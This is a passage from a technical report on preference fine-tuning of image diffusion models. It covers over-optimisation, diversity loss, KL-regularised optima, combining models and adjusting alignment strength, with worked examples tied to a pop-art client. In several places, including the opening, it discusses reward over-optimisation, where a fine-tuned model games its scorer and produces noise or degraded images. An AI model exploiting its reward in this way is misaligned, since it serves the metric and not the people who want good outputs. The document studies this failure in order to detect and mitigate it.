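Extreme over-optimisation is easy to spot. When Black and colleagues rewarded large image files for too long, the model stopped drawing recognisable subjects and produced noise. Gradual damage is harder to notice, and the pop-art team is at particular risk because it plans to train on CLIP's score for how well an image matches the words "pop art". In the DRaFT experiments, a model trained on CLIP's score for "a raccoon washing dishes" improved its score, but its image quality deteriorated after many steps. If the team trains on CLIP, it shouldn't rely on PickScore or HPSv2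 as its only second judge, since both are derived from the same kind of network. HPSv3 would be a better choice.

### Loss of variety

A reward model scores one image at a time, so 50 copies of an excellent poster get the same average as 50 different excellent posters. Maximising the average reward therefore does nothing to preserve variety. In theory, the ideal solution p* preserves more variety, because images with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. In practice, variety can still be lost, because a low β exaggerates small differences in reward and training only approximates p*.

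Li and colleagues, who developed TMPO, compared it with GRPO in a toy experiment where several clusters of outputs were equally acceptable. GRPO collapsed onto one cluster even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered them all.

Measuring variety requires many images for the same prompt. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* uses 40 images for each of 25 prompts, converts each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, and averages the squared distance between every pair. Li and colleagues use ten images per prompt and a measure called log geometric mean distance (LGMD):

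LGMD = average over pairs of log( ‖z_i − z_j‖ / √D )

Here z is the compressed image and D is how many numbers it contains. The logarithm makes LGMD much more sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose a model makes four posters, three of them almost identical. Three of the six pairwise distances are 0.1 and the other three are 1.0. A second model makes four posters that are all 0.71 apart. The average squared distance is about 0.5 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. The average logarithm is −1.15 for the first model and −0.34 for the second.

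The two measures also differ in what they count as variety. LGMD uses compressed images, which keep layout and colour, so moving the same cat across the picture probably counts as variety in LGMD but makes little difference to the CLIP measure. A team that wants different ideas for a poster should use the CLIP measure and look for near-duplicates.

Li and colleagues report that TMPO improved diversity on FLUX.1-dev by an average of 9.1% over the best earlier methods, across tests of human preference, composition and text rendering. This figure compares fine-tuned models with each other, so a developer who wants to know how much variety fine-tuning has removed has to run the same prompts through the base model as well. LGMD differences are easier to interpret than percentages, since a rise of 0.1 means typical distances have grown by about 11%.

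Lost variety is difficult to restore by changing the reward. The researchers tried to stop DRaFT's images from all looking alike by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's internal signals during training, but this didn't work. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

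### Unwanted changes in style and content

Some changes are easy to miss because each image looks good by itself. When Black and colleagues trained for fit to the prompt, nearly all the images became more like cartoons or artwork, although style wasn't part of the reward. They suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities may have been mostly cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA, which described the images for the reward, may recognise simple cartoons more easily. A developer could test the second explanation by scoring photographs and cartoons of the same scene before training. If the cartoons score higher, the reward encourages the change in style.

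*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports a related problem in a model trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The model sometimes produced detailed images even when prompted for a simple drawing. Ordinary test prompts could easily miss this, because extra detail often looks like an improvement unless the prompt rules it out.

Tests for these changes need prompts on which the unwanted change would be a clear mistake. The following measurements use tools that already appear in this field, and each compares the fine-tuned model with the base model:

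| Possible change | Test prompts | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards cartoons | Scenes with no stated style | Share of images that CLIP matches better to "illustration" than to "photograph" |
| Unrequested people | Empty landscapes, buildings and objects | Share of images in which an object detector finds a person |
| Unrequested detail | Simple drawings and flat colours | Average size of the compressed image file |
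| Weaker fit to the prompt | Stated objects, counts and colours | GenEval score |

The test for unrequested detail is especially relevant to the pop-art client. Much pop art uses flat colour and simple outlines, so a model that has learned to fill every surface with texture could be a worse starting point than the base model, even if it scores higher on all the usual judges. The team could generate 100 posters in flat colours with each model and compare the file sizes before deciding which one to train further.

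## Why a changed objective calls for different weights

Suppose the file-size test shows that the pop-art team's fine-tuned model can no longer draw flat colours. The team can't just remove the old reward from the model and insert a new one, because no part of the weights stores the reward separately. Preference fine-tuning adjusts all of the weights to bring the model closer to the ideal distribution p*, which is proportional to p_ref · exp(r/β) and so depends on the base model p_ref, the reward r and the regularisation strength β. Changing any of the three changes p*, and a network generally needs different weights to produce the new p*. In some cases, however, the new p* is a simple function of distributions that the team already has models for.

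### A model with three images

Imagine a base model that can make only three images, A, B and C. The table shows how often it makes each one, along with two rewards and the ideal model for each reward at β = 1:

| Image | Base model | Reward 1 | Optimum for reward 1 | Reward 2 | Optimum for reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.04 |

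We get the first optimum by multiplying the base probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2), which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and then dividing each result by their total of 2.79.

We can't tell from the first optimum alone which reward produced it. A reward of (0, 2, 4) at β = 2 gives the same probabilities. So does a reward of about (0, 0.49, 1.08) at β = 1 with a base model that makes all three images equally often. If we know β, dividing the optimum by the base probabilities reveals the reward up to a constant. But this requires the probability of each finished image, which nobody can compute for a real diffusion model.

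Suppose a client wants both rewards to count equally. Their average is (1, 1, 1), which favours no image, so the ideal model is the base model. We can get this result from the two optima without knowing the rewards. For each image, we multiply its two probabilities, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This normalised geometric mean gives exactly the base model's probabilities, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The method works because the reward is in the exponent, and a geometric mean averages exponents.

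The plain average of the two optima, (0.48, 0.23, 0.29), is what the team would get by tossing a coin before each image to decide which of the two models to use. It isn't the ideal model for the averaged reward.

The same method works when the strength changes. The geometric mean of the base model and the first optimum is exactly the optimum for reward 1 at β = 2, which is about (0.33, 0.32, 0.35).

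A third reward, (0, 1, 0), has its optimum at about (0.33, 0.54, 0.13), which no weighted sum of rewards 1 and 2 can produce. Rewards 1 and 2 both score B exactly halfway between A and C, so every weighted sum of them does too, even if some weights are negative. As a result, the square of B's probability divided by the product of A's and C's stays at its base-model value of 0.9 in every model we can build this way. At the third reward's optimum, that ratio is 6.65.

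If there were only three images, adding a model trained on the third reward would cover every possible reward. But real rewards rank a practically endless number of images, so a few trained models cover only a tiny share of the possible objectives.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, provide a comparison on a real model. They used Flow-GRPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards, and then measured each model on all three:

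| Training reward | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.65 |
| PickScore | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 |
| Text accuracy | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.93 |

Training on PickScore also improved the other two rewards, probably because people prefer images that match the prompt. Training on text accuracy barely improved GenEval or PickScore, so a team that had trained only on text accuracy would still have to do nearly all the training for general appeal if the client then asked for it.

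The effect of a reward also depends on the base model. In the same experiments, training on PickScore raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on VILA, a network that rates how attractive an image is, from 6.03 to 6.76. Training on the same reward lowered FLUX.1-dev's score from 6.63 to 5.51.

### The control term

A real diffusion model never chooses from a list of finished images. It works on noisy images, so preference fine-tuning has to change what happens at every denoising step. Cheng and colleagues derive exactly what the change should be:

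f_aligned(x_t, t) = f_base(x_t, t) − v(t) · u(x_t, t)

u(x_t, t) = ∇ log E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t ]

Here f is the drift, the average direction in which the noisy image moves, and v(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The minus sign appears because generation runs backwards in time, so the model moves in the direction of u. The expectation is over the clean images x₀ that the base model might produce from the noisy image x_t. The term u, which Cheng and colleagues call the control term, shifts the noisy image towards versions that the base model would turn into high-reward images, and the exponential gives the images with the highest rewards the most influence.

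The proof adds noise to p*. The probability of a noisy image x_t is then a sum over clean images, in which each term is p_ref(x₀) · exp(r(x₀)/β) times the chance that noise turns x₀ into x_t. By Bayes' rule, p_ref(x₀) times that chance equals the base model's probability of x_t times the probability that x_t came from x₀. Therefore

p*_t(x_t) = constant · p_ref,t(x_t) · E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t ]

where the subscript t marks the distributions after noise. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the constant. What remains is the base model's own direction plus u.

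Retraining for a new reward would be unnecessary if a program could compute u while generating an image, but the expectation has no formula. The program would have to estimate it by finishing the image many times from each noisy stage. With 50 denoising steps and 100 completions at each step, one image would take about 127,500 network runs instead of 50. Even 100 completions could be far too few, because at a low β the result could depend on a high-reward image that appears once in several thousand attempts.

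Fine-tuning avoids this calculation by training the network to predict the sum of the base drift and the control term. The team can recover the control term by subtracting the base model's prediction from the fine-tuned model's prediction on the same noisy image, but the result applies only to the old reward and the old β. The expectation also uses the base model's completions, so a new base model changes the control term even when the reward and β stay the same.

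### Why the control terms don't add up

The three-image example shows what happens if we average two control terms. Take three noisy images at the same noise level, and suppose the base model would turn each into A, B or C with the probabilities shown. The remaining columns give log E[exp(r)], the quantity whose gradient is the control term:

| Noisy image | Chances of A, B, C | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average of the two | Correct value for the averaged reward |
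|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Leaning towards A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.46 | 1.85 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Certain to be A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The correct value is the same everywhere, so its gradient is zero and the model should behave like the base model. But the average of the two values is highest for the undecided image, so averaging the control terms would push generation towards noisy images that could still become anything, which neither client asked for.

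Exact geometric means work for finished images but fail here because the result depends on whether noise is added before or after taking the mean. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes this point about averaging the predictions of several diffusion models. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) shows that the order also matters for changes of strength, because raising a distribution to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first.

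The error can be arbitrarily large. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) combine two bell curves with the same centre, one with variance ε and the other with variance 1/ε. Their equally weighted geometric mean has variance 2ε/(1 + ε²), but averaging the models' directions at every step, without added randomness, produces a variance of 1. With ε = 0.1, that is about five times the correct variance, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

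Sometimes the order makes no difference. Soiffer and colleagues note that when two conditions affect separate parts of an image, such as a couch on the floor and a painting on the wall, adding their effects at every step gives exactly the right distribution if the models are perfect. In some cases, the same holds for separable qualities such as style and content. Two preference rewards will rarely be this independent, since sharper detail, for example, may raise both an aesthetic score and a PickScore.

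Replacing log E[exp(r/β)] with the plain average E[r/β] also makes the terms add up. This gives 0.7 and 1.3 for the undecided image, and their average is exactly 1. Cheng and colleagues use this approximation to combine models. They prove a bound on its error that shrinks near the end of denoising, or whenever the noisy image already makes the reward predictable, and grows when β is very small. At very small β, the exact quantity depends almost entirely on the best possible outcome, while the approximation still uses the average one. For the undecided image and reward 1, the exact quantity at β = 0.1 is 18.4, while the approximation gives 7.

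*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* criticises this approach because the approximation error is difficult to quantify, and changes the training objective instead. At each step, the new objective scores a choice by the average reward the base model would earn by continuing from there. These averages are additive, so models trained this way can be combined exactly. But the new objective differs from the one that defines p*, and the combination is exact only if the models reach the new objective's optimum. The approximation is now in the objective rather than in how the models are combined, which may still be worthwhile if the resulting images are better.

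All of this assumes that each network has learned its distribution perfectly. Soiffer and colleagues tested what happens when it hasn't, using two-dimensional points so they could compare the results with the right answer. They also tried a correction that runs many generations in parallel and favours those that best fit the combined distribution. In a case where the desired points were rare in the training data, the correction reduced the error from 0.64 to 0.08 with exact formulas. With networks trained on 10,000 points, it increased the error from 0.85 to 2.83 because it amplified the networks' mistakes.

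They saw a similar pattern with pictures of rooms. When the training data contained hardly any rooms with both a couch and a coffee table, the combined model never drew the two together, and its images were badly warped. These models learned ordinary image categories rather than preferences, but the same risk should apply to models tuned on preferences. Combining fine-tuned models is safest when each one already makes the kind of image the team wants.

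### Five kinds of change

The formula for p* separates the changes that a team can handle with its existing models from those that require new information:

| What changes | Recoverable in principle from existing models? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation strength | Yes | The base model and one fine-tuned model |
| Balance among rewards already trained | Yes | One fine-tuned model for each reward |
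| A new reward | No, unless it is a weighted sum of the old ones | A new run, or steering at generation |
| A new user or group | Only if a mix of the old rewards fits their taste | Some of their choices, to look for a mix |
| A new base model | Yes on paper | The new base model, the old one and its fine-tuned version |

Combining models saves the most training when the balance between rewards changes, because the number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of rewards. If the weights move in steps of a quarter, there are 5 weightings of two rewards, 15 of three and 35 of four. A developer who combines models needs to fine-tune only one per reward, rather than one per weighting.

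The pop-art client's request is a new reward. Giving the aesthetic reward a negative weight would favor any image that scores low on the aesthetic predictor. That includes Warhol's paintings, but also many images that aren't pop art, such as blurred or badly composed ones.

A new user's preferences may or may not require a new reward. To find out, the team can ask the user to choose between pairs of images, score every image with the existing rewards, and fit the weights that best predict the choices. It should then test those weights on choices it held out. If they predict these choices hardly better than guessing, the user cares about something that the existing rewards don't measure, and no combination of the old models will provide it.

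For a new base model, the calculation multiplies the new base probabilities by the old fine-tuned probabilities and divides by the old base probabilities. If the new base model in the three-image example makes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the calculation gives (0.04, 0.17, 0.78), the exact optimum for reward 1. With real models, the old and new versions also have to share a latent space.

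Soiffer and colleagues tested this combination, which multiplies two distributions together and divides by a third. The adjustment comes from the old models, so it is least reliable for images they rarely made. If a team switches to a new base model because it can draw things the old one couldn't, the adjustment will probably be worst for images of those things.

### Continuing from the fine-tuned model or restarting from the base

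When a new run is necessary, the team can start it from the base model or from the model it has already fine-tuned. It must also choose the reference model for the KL penalty, and the mathematics depends only on this second choice. Suppose the team has trained on reward 1 and now wants reward 2 instead. If the penalty refers to the original base model, the optimum is (0.78, 0.17, 0.04) wherever training starts. If the penalty refers to the fine-tuned model, reward 1 stays in the formula and the optimum is

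p_ref · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) / Z

The two rewards then cancel out, and a perfect second run would return the original base model. The fine-tuned model is the right reference only when the new reward is meant to add to the old one rather than replace it.

Training software may use the most recent model as the reference without the user noticing. After every iteration, *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) updates the model that generates the training images, and each improvement builds on that updated model. The basic algorithm has no term that pulls the weights back to the original base. Methods that drop the KL penalty, such as DDPO, also lack one. With these methods, a second run that starts from the fine-tuned model may keep much of the old reward's influence.

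Even with the right reference, a fine-tuned model can be a poor starting point because it may rarely generate the images that score highly under the new reward. Suppose the earlier run used reward 2 with β = 0.2. The base model generates image C once in 5 attempts, but the optimal model for that run generates it about once in 55,000. If the client now wants C, a method that learns from its own rollouts would hardly ever sample one.

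*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the KL penalty may not solve this problem. The program estimates the penalty from images the current model generates, so once the model stops producing some kind of image, nothing in the training data pushes it to start again. In the paper's experiments with GRPO, the range of images kept shrinking as training went on. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO also loses variety, even though the policy's entropy, a measure of the randomness in its denoising steps, stays constant. For a Gaussian step, entropy depends only on how much noise the sampler adds, so a team can't use it to check whether the finished images still vary.

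A team that expects its objective to change could preserve variety during the first run. Liu and colleagues do this by dropping outlying images from each group, adding noise to the prompt's numerical representation, and rewarding differences between images. At the same reward, their models' diversity was 4% to 81% higher than that of the comparison methods.

The evidence on forgetting is more favourable to continuing, but it comes from other fields. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed examples, in language models and simulated robots. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Across both methods, the KL divergence from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks and also found little forgetting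 with reinforcement learning, but a lot with supervised fine-tuning. This is because supervised training raises the probability of its examples even if the starting model was very unlikely to produce them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model already produces.

If this holds for image models, a series of rollout-based runs should do less damage than repeated training on stored images. But retaining the effects of earlier training is useful only if the team still wants them. The pop-art team wants to remove the preference for texture, so a model that forgets very little could be a disadvantage.

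In experiments on image models, Chen and colleagues trained a LoRA for each reward, merged the LoRAs into the base model, and repeated the process from the merged model. With the total number of training steps fixed, the model from ten rounds scored 12% higher on GenEval, 11% higher on text accuracy and 1.6% higher on PickScore than the model from a single round. Continuing from a fine-tuned model therefore works when the objectives stay the same. They didn't test what happens when one reward replaces another.

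Restarting from the base model is therefore safer when replacing a reward, while continuing from the fine-tuned model is more attractive when adding one. Restarting is easy with LoRA because the team only has to remove the old correction, but it loses any progress that the two objectives had in common. For pop art and the aesthetic predictor, that is probably not much.

The team can check this before it commits to a long run. It could generate 200 posters with each model and count how many already look like pop art, which would take about 1.1 GPU-hours at ten seconds an image. If the fine-tuned model produces far fewer than the base model, the team should restart from the base model. If the numbers are similar, a short training run from each would show which learns faster and which keeps more variety.

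## Changing how strongly a model is aligned, without retraining

The pop-art team may not need another run if the client likes the new style but finds it too heavy, with thick outlines and comic-book dots on every poster. The reward is still right, and the client only wants a weaker push towards it, which means a higher β. The team can use the base and fine-tuned models it already has to produce the strengths in between.

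### Scaling the LoRA weights

The simplest method is to scale the LoRA correction by a factor s, so that a fine-tuned layer uses W + s·B·A instead of W + B·A. Setting s to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The program can add the scaled correction to W before generating images, so each image takes no longer than usual.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* compares scaling the LoRA weights with two other ways of limiting over-optimisation. Early stopping uses a checkpoint from earlier in the run, while the KL penalty required a separate training run for each penalty weight. The researchers trained models on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the improvement carried over to another preference model. Scaling the LoRA weights worked best, but their KL penalty compared the fine-tuned and original models' predictions only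 at the last denoising step. A penalty on every step, like DPOK's, might have done better.

The factor s has no exact relationship with β. A network applies its layers one after another, so halving every correction doesn't halve the change in the output. For example, if two layers each leave their input unchanged in the base model and double it after fine-tuning, the base network multiplies its input by 1 and the fine-tuned one by 4. At s = 0.5, each layer multiplies by 1.5 and the network by 2.25, less than the halfway value of 2.5. Real networks are far more complicated, so the team has to choose s by looking at images. Generating 100 posters at each of five settings would take about 1.4 GPU-hours at ten seconds an image.

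### Mixing two models at every step

DeRaDiff, the method that Manujith and colleagues developed, combines the models' outputs instead of their weights, so it also works when fine-tuning has changed the whole network. It extends the geometric mean from the three-image example. Raising the base model's probabilities to the power 1 − λ and the ideal fine-tuned model's to the power λ gives, apart from a constant,

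p_ref^(1−λ) · [ p_ref · exp(r/β) ]^λ = p_ref · exp( r / (β/λ) )

This is the ideal model for the same reward at strength β/λ:

| λ | Effective strength | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | The base model |
| Between 0 and 1 | Higher than β | Between the base and fine-tuned models |
| 1 | β | The fine-tuned model |
| Above 1 | Lower than β | Further from the base than the fine-tuned model |

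To imitate a particular strength, the team sets λ to the β it trained with divided by the β it wants. For a model trained at β = 2,000, λ = 0.4 imitates β = 5,000 and λ = 4 imitates β = 500. The formula is exact for finished images, even when λ is above 1. In the three-image example, applying λ = 2 to the first optimum gives about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which is the optimum for reward 1 at β = 0.5.

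With real diffusion models, the probabilities of finished images are intractable, so DeRaDiff applies the mixture to each denoising step, where both models use a Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, and a weighted sum of two quadratics is another quadratic, so the mixture is a Gaussian too. With mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² for the base model, and μ₂ and σ₂² for the fine-tuned one, its variance and mean are

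1/σ_new² = (1 − λ)/σ₁² + λ/σ₂²

μ_new = σ_new² · [ (1 − λ)·μ₁/σ₁² + λ·μ₂/σ₂² ]

For one of the numbers that make up the noisy image, the base model might predict a mean of 0.30 for the next value and the fine-tuned model a mean of 0.50, both with a variance of 0.04. With λ = 0.4, the first formula gives 15 + 10 = 25, so the new variance is 1/25, which is still 0.04. The new mean is 0.04 × (15 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.50) = 0.38, which is the weighted average 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50. The program draws the next value from this Gaussian, does the same for the rest of the image, and gives the result to both networks for the next step.

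If the fine-tuned model had a variance of 0.02 instead, the mean would be 0.41, because the formula gives more weight to the model with the lower variance. The sampler usually sets the variance, so two models that share a sampler have equal variances and DeRaDiff averages their predictions.

Manujith and colleagues warn that the new variance may stop being positive when λ is above 1, which would leave no valid Gaussian to draw from. This can happen only if the two models' variances differ. At λ = 1.5, the fine-tuned model's variance would have to be more than three times the base model's. With equal variances, the new variance stays the same at any λ, but the mean moves beyond both predictions, to 0.60 in the example. Extrapolation is more likely to cause trouble by magnifying the difference between the two predictions, including any errors in it, which become four times as large at λ = 4.

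The same averaging works for flow-matching models. Jin, Qiu and colleagues average the two models' velocities, using a weight w in place of λ (*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, 2025). Cheng and colleagues also proposed a version of this strength control.

Mixing step by step is only an approximation, for the same reason that control terms can't simply be added together. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* criticises DeRaDiff for mixing this way without theoretical justification, although its own sampler uses the same formulas. The paper's proof of exactness doesn't cover Manujith and colleagues' models, which they trained with Diffusion-DPO, so DeRaDiff's accuracy has to be measured.

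### How closely it matches retraining

Manujith and colleagues tested DeRaDiff on the SDXL models from their six-value sweep of β. They used each model in turn as the anchor (the fine-tuned model in the mixture) to imitate the other five. For each setting, they generated images for 500 prompts and compared the average PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores with those of the model being imitated.

With the β = 2,000 model as the anchor, errors on the three scores were at most 0.30% for higher values of β and at most 1.35% for lower values. The 1.35% error was on PickScore at β = 500.

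These percentages look impressive, but five of the six trained models had nearly identical PickScores to begin with, so any one of the five predicts the others to within about 0.3%. A fairer test is whether DeRaDiff does better than making no adjustment. The table compares its errors with those from using the β = 2,000 model unchanged, calculated from the published scores:

| Target β | λ | PickScore error, DeRaDiff (%) | PickScore error, no adjustment (%) | HPSv2 error, DeRaDiff (%) | HPSv2 error, no adjustment (%) |
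|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

PickScore provides almost no evidence that the adjustment works for the three higher targets, because there was hardly any change to reproduce. HPSv2 is more informative. The trained models' scores fell from 0.2921 at β = 2,000 to 0.2903 at β = 10,000, and DeRaDiff's fell slightly further, from 0.2921 to 0.2897.

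The 1.35% error at β = 500 is more than half the size of a typical gain from fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's PickScore by only about 2.4% in total. DeRaDiff still correctly predicted that β = 500 would score worse than β = 2,000. At β = 1,000, it wrongly predicted that PickScore would drop to 0.2296, when the retrained model scored 0.2314. A team that trusted this prediction would have ruled out the highest-scoring of the six settings.

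Across all six anchors, the average PickScore error was 0.15% when λ was below 1 and 2.1% when λ was above 1, where DeRaDiff usually scored too low. Some of the tests with λ above 1 were extreme, such as imitating β = 500 from β = 10,000, which requires λ = 20. Even so, a team that wants to explore several strengths should train at the lowest β it is seriously considering and use DeRaDiff to imitate the higher ones.

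Two models can also have matching average scores but produce different images. Manujith and colleagues caution that some of DeRaDiff's images look different from the retrained model's, which matters if a client has already approved a particular poster. The team should compare images made from the same prompts and starting noise before treating the two models as interchangeable.

### Recovering from over-optimisation

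Mixing might also repair an over-optimised model. Manujith and colleagues tested this with SDXL models trained at β = 250, 500 and 750, which they judged severely, moderately and mildly over-optimised. They used DeRaDiff to imitate a healthy model trained at β = 2,000, and measured the difference from the healthy model's images on 1,000 prompts. Their measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

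| β of the over-optimised model | λ | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The two worst models moved much closer to the healthy one, and the published examples show lurid colours and contrast returning to normal. But FID is above zero even for two batches of images from the same model, especially with only 1,000 images in each. All three mixtures ended up with an FID near 50, and without a figure for two batches from the healthy model, it isn't clear how much of that reflects a real difference between the models.

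The results also lack a comparison with the base model. At λ = 0.125, seven-eighths of each prediction comes from the base model, so the mixture may look better mainly because it contains so little fine-tuning. A team that tries this repair would need to score the base model too, to check that the mixture keeps some of the improvement from fine-tuning.

### Pushing beyond the trained strength

Jin and colleagues had more success with weights above 1. They tested models that other researchers had already fine-tuned, including a Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model that Flow-GRPO had trained to write requested text in images:

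| Weight w | Text accuracy (%) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 54.3 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5 | 5.28 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 88.6 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0 | 5.00 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2.8 added 4.4 percentage points of accuracy and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20, the same drop the original fine-tuning had caused. A weight of 0.4 kept about 70% of the accuracy gain. A developer could reasonably use a high weight for a poster with a long slogan and a low weight for a poster with a single word.

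For a model trained on PickScore, a weight of 2.2 raised the PickScore from 23.29 to 23.58 and the aesthetic score from 6.45 to 6.64, while ImageReward stayed almost the same. But a higher weight doesn't always strengthen the effect. A DDPO model trained to produce large image files made files 1.35 times as large as the base model's. A weight of 1.6 increased this ratio to 1.43, but a weight of 3 increased it only to 1.37.

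These results are compatible with DeRaDiff's large errors above 1, because extrapolation can improve a model without reproducing the effect of retraining. Jin and colleagues checked whether scores rose, while Manujith and colleagues checked whether scores matched those of a model retrained at a lower β. Jin and colleagues also mostly used moderate weights, and they relied on automatic scores, so the increases could partly reflect over-optimisation.

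They tested the link with β directly only in a toy problem where the data were single numbers, and the mixed models' outputs closely matched the theoretical curves. They note that methods such as GRPO aren't designed to produce p*, so for many fine-tuned models the weight is a useful control but doesn't correspond to a particular β.

### Choosing β with fewer training runs

A sweep over N values of β takes N training runs. DeRaDiff needs only one, so it saves two-thirds of the training compute for three values and 90% for ten. At 336 GPU-hours per SDXL run, it saves 1,680 GPU-hours on a sweep of six values.

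Testing the settings takes far less compute. Generating 500 images at each of four values of λ would take about 11 GPU-hours, assuming each image takes 20 seconds with two models. Manujith and colleagues also outline an automatic search, which fits a curve to the scores measured so far and uses it to pick the next λ. With only one number to choose, a few evenly spaced values are probably enough, and the team can look at the images instead of relying on a reward score that may favour over-optimised ones.

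The drawback is slower generation, because every denoising step runs both models. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* measured 10.14 seconds per image with two Stable Diffusion 1.5 models and 5.08 seconds with one. Whether the extra GPU time stays below that of a full sweep depends on how many images the team generates, although Manujith and colleagues state that it always does. If the second model adds ten seconds to each SDXL image, the extra time reaches 336 GPU-hours after about 121,000 images and cancels out all the time saved by avoiding a six-run sweep after about 605,000.

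A team making a few thousand posters can therefore keep using the mixture. A busy image service should use it only to find a good strength, then train one model at that β, which takes two runs in total instead of six. If the fine-tuned model uses LoRA, scaling the weights is worth trying first because it adds no generation time. Manujith and colleagues compared DeRaDiff only with retrained models, so it isn't clear how often the second network produces better images than scaling.

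For the pop-art client, either method would cut the original plan from 15 runs to five, or from 5,040 GPU-hours to 1,680. The team could train each of the five reward weightings once, at the lowest of the three strengths, and adjust the strength afterwards.

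## Changing the balance between several objectives

The pop-art team's five remaining runs all use the same two rewards, pop-art style and general appeal. They differ only in the preference weights, which set how much each reward counts:

r_w = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

The preference weights add up to one. Five weightings of two rewards are manageable, but if the client adds a third reward, for spelling the brand name correctly, there are 66 ways to divide the weight in steps of 0.1 (12 × 11 / 2). At 336 GPU-hours per run, training a model for each weighting would take 22,176 GPU-hours, while training one for each reward would take 1,008. With a fourth reward, there would be 286 models to train for the weightings, or four for the rewards.

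In theory, the single-reward models are enough, because the geometric mean of their ideal distributions is the ideal distribution for the weighted sum, as in the three-image example. Nobody can compute that mean for real images, so researchers have tried averaging the models' network weights, averaging their predictions, and training one model that takes the preference weights as an input. None of these approaches needs a reward model at generation time.

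### Averaging the network weights

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed fine-tuning a separate copy of the base model for each reward and then averaging the copies:

θ(w) = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂ + …

Averaging the fine-tuned weights produces one ordinary network, so an image takes no longer to generate than before. With LoRA, each layer's weight matrix becomes W + w₁·B₁A₁ + w₂·B₂A₂. The program should average the products rather than the factors, because multiplying an averaged B by an averaged A produces terms such as B₁A₂, which did not occur in any training run.

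*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* combined a LoRA trained on PickScore with another trained on HPSv2, setting each one's multiplier independently so that both effects could be turned up at once. The mixed models' images were more saturated and more detailed than the base model's. The evidence is example images without scores. PickScore and HPSv2 also come from the same original network, so this was an easy pair to combine.

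As with scaling a single LoRA, averaging the weights doesn't average the outputs. Suppose the base network has two layers that each multiply their input by 1. Training on one reward changes the multipliers to 4 and 1, and training on the other changes them to 1 and 4. Both fine-tuned networks multiply their input by 4, but the averaged network multiplies it by 2.5 twice, or by 6.25 overall.

### Blending the denoising steps

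Cheng and colleagues average the models' predictions instead. Their method, DB-MPA (Diffusion Blend for multi-preference alignment), gives the same noisy image to every single-reward model at each denoising step and moves the image in the averaged direction:

f_w(x_t, t) = w₁·f₁(x_t, t) + w₂·f₂(x_t, t) + …

This also averages the control terms, which add up only if we approximate log E[exp(r/β)] by E[r/β]. Cheng and colleagues call the error from this approximation the Jensen gap.

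For two rewards, a second-order expansion gives a rough estimate of how far the blended value exceeds the correct one:

excess ≈ w₁·w₂ · Var(r₁ − r₂) / (2β²)

Var(r₁ − r₂) measures how much the difference between the two rewards still varies among the possible clean images. In the three-image example with equal weights, the formula gives 0.31 for the undecided image (the true value is 0.29) and 0.14 for the one leaning towards A (the true value is 0.15).

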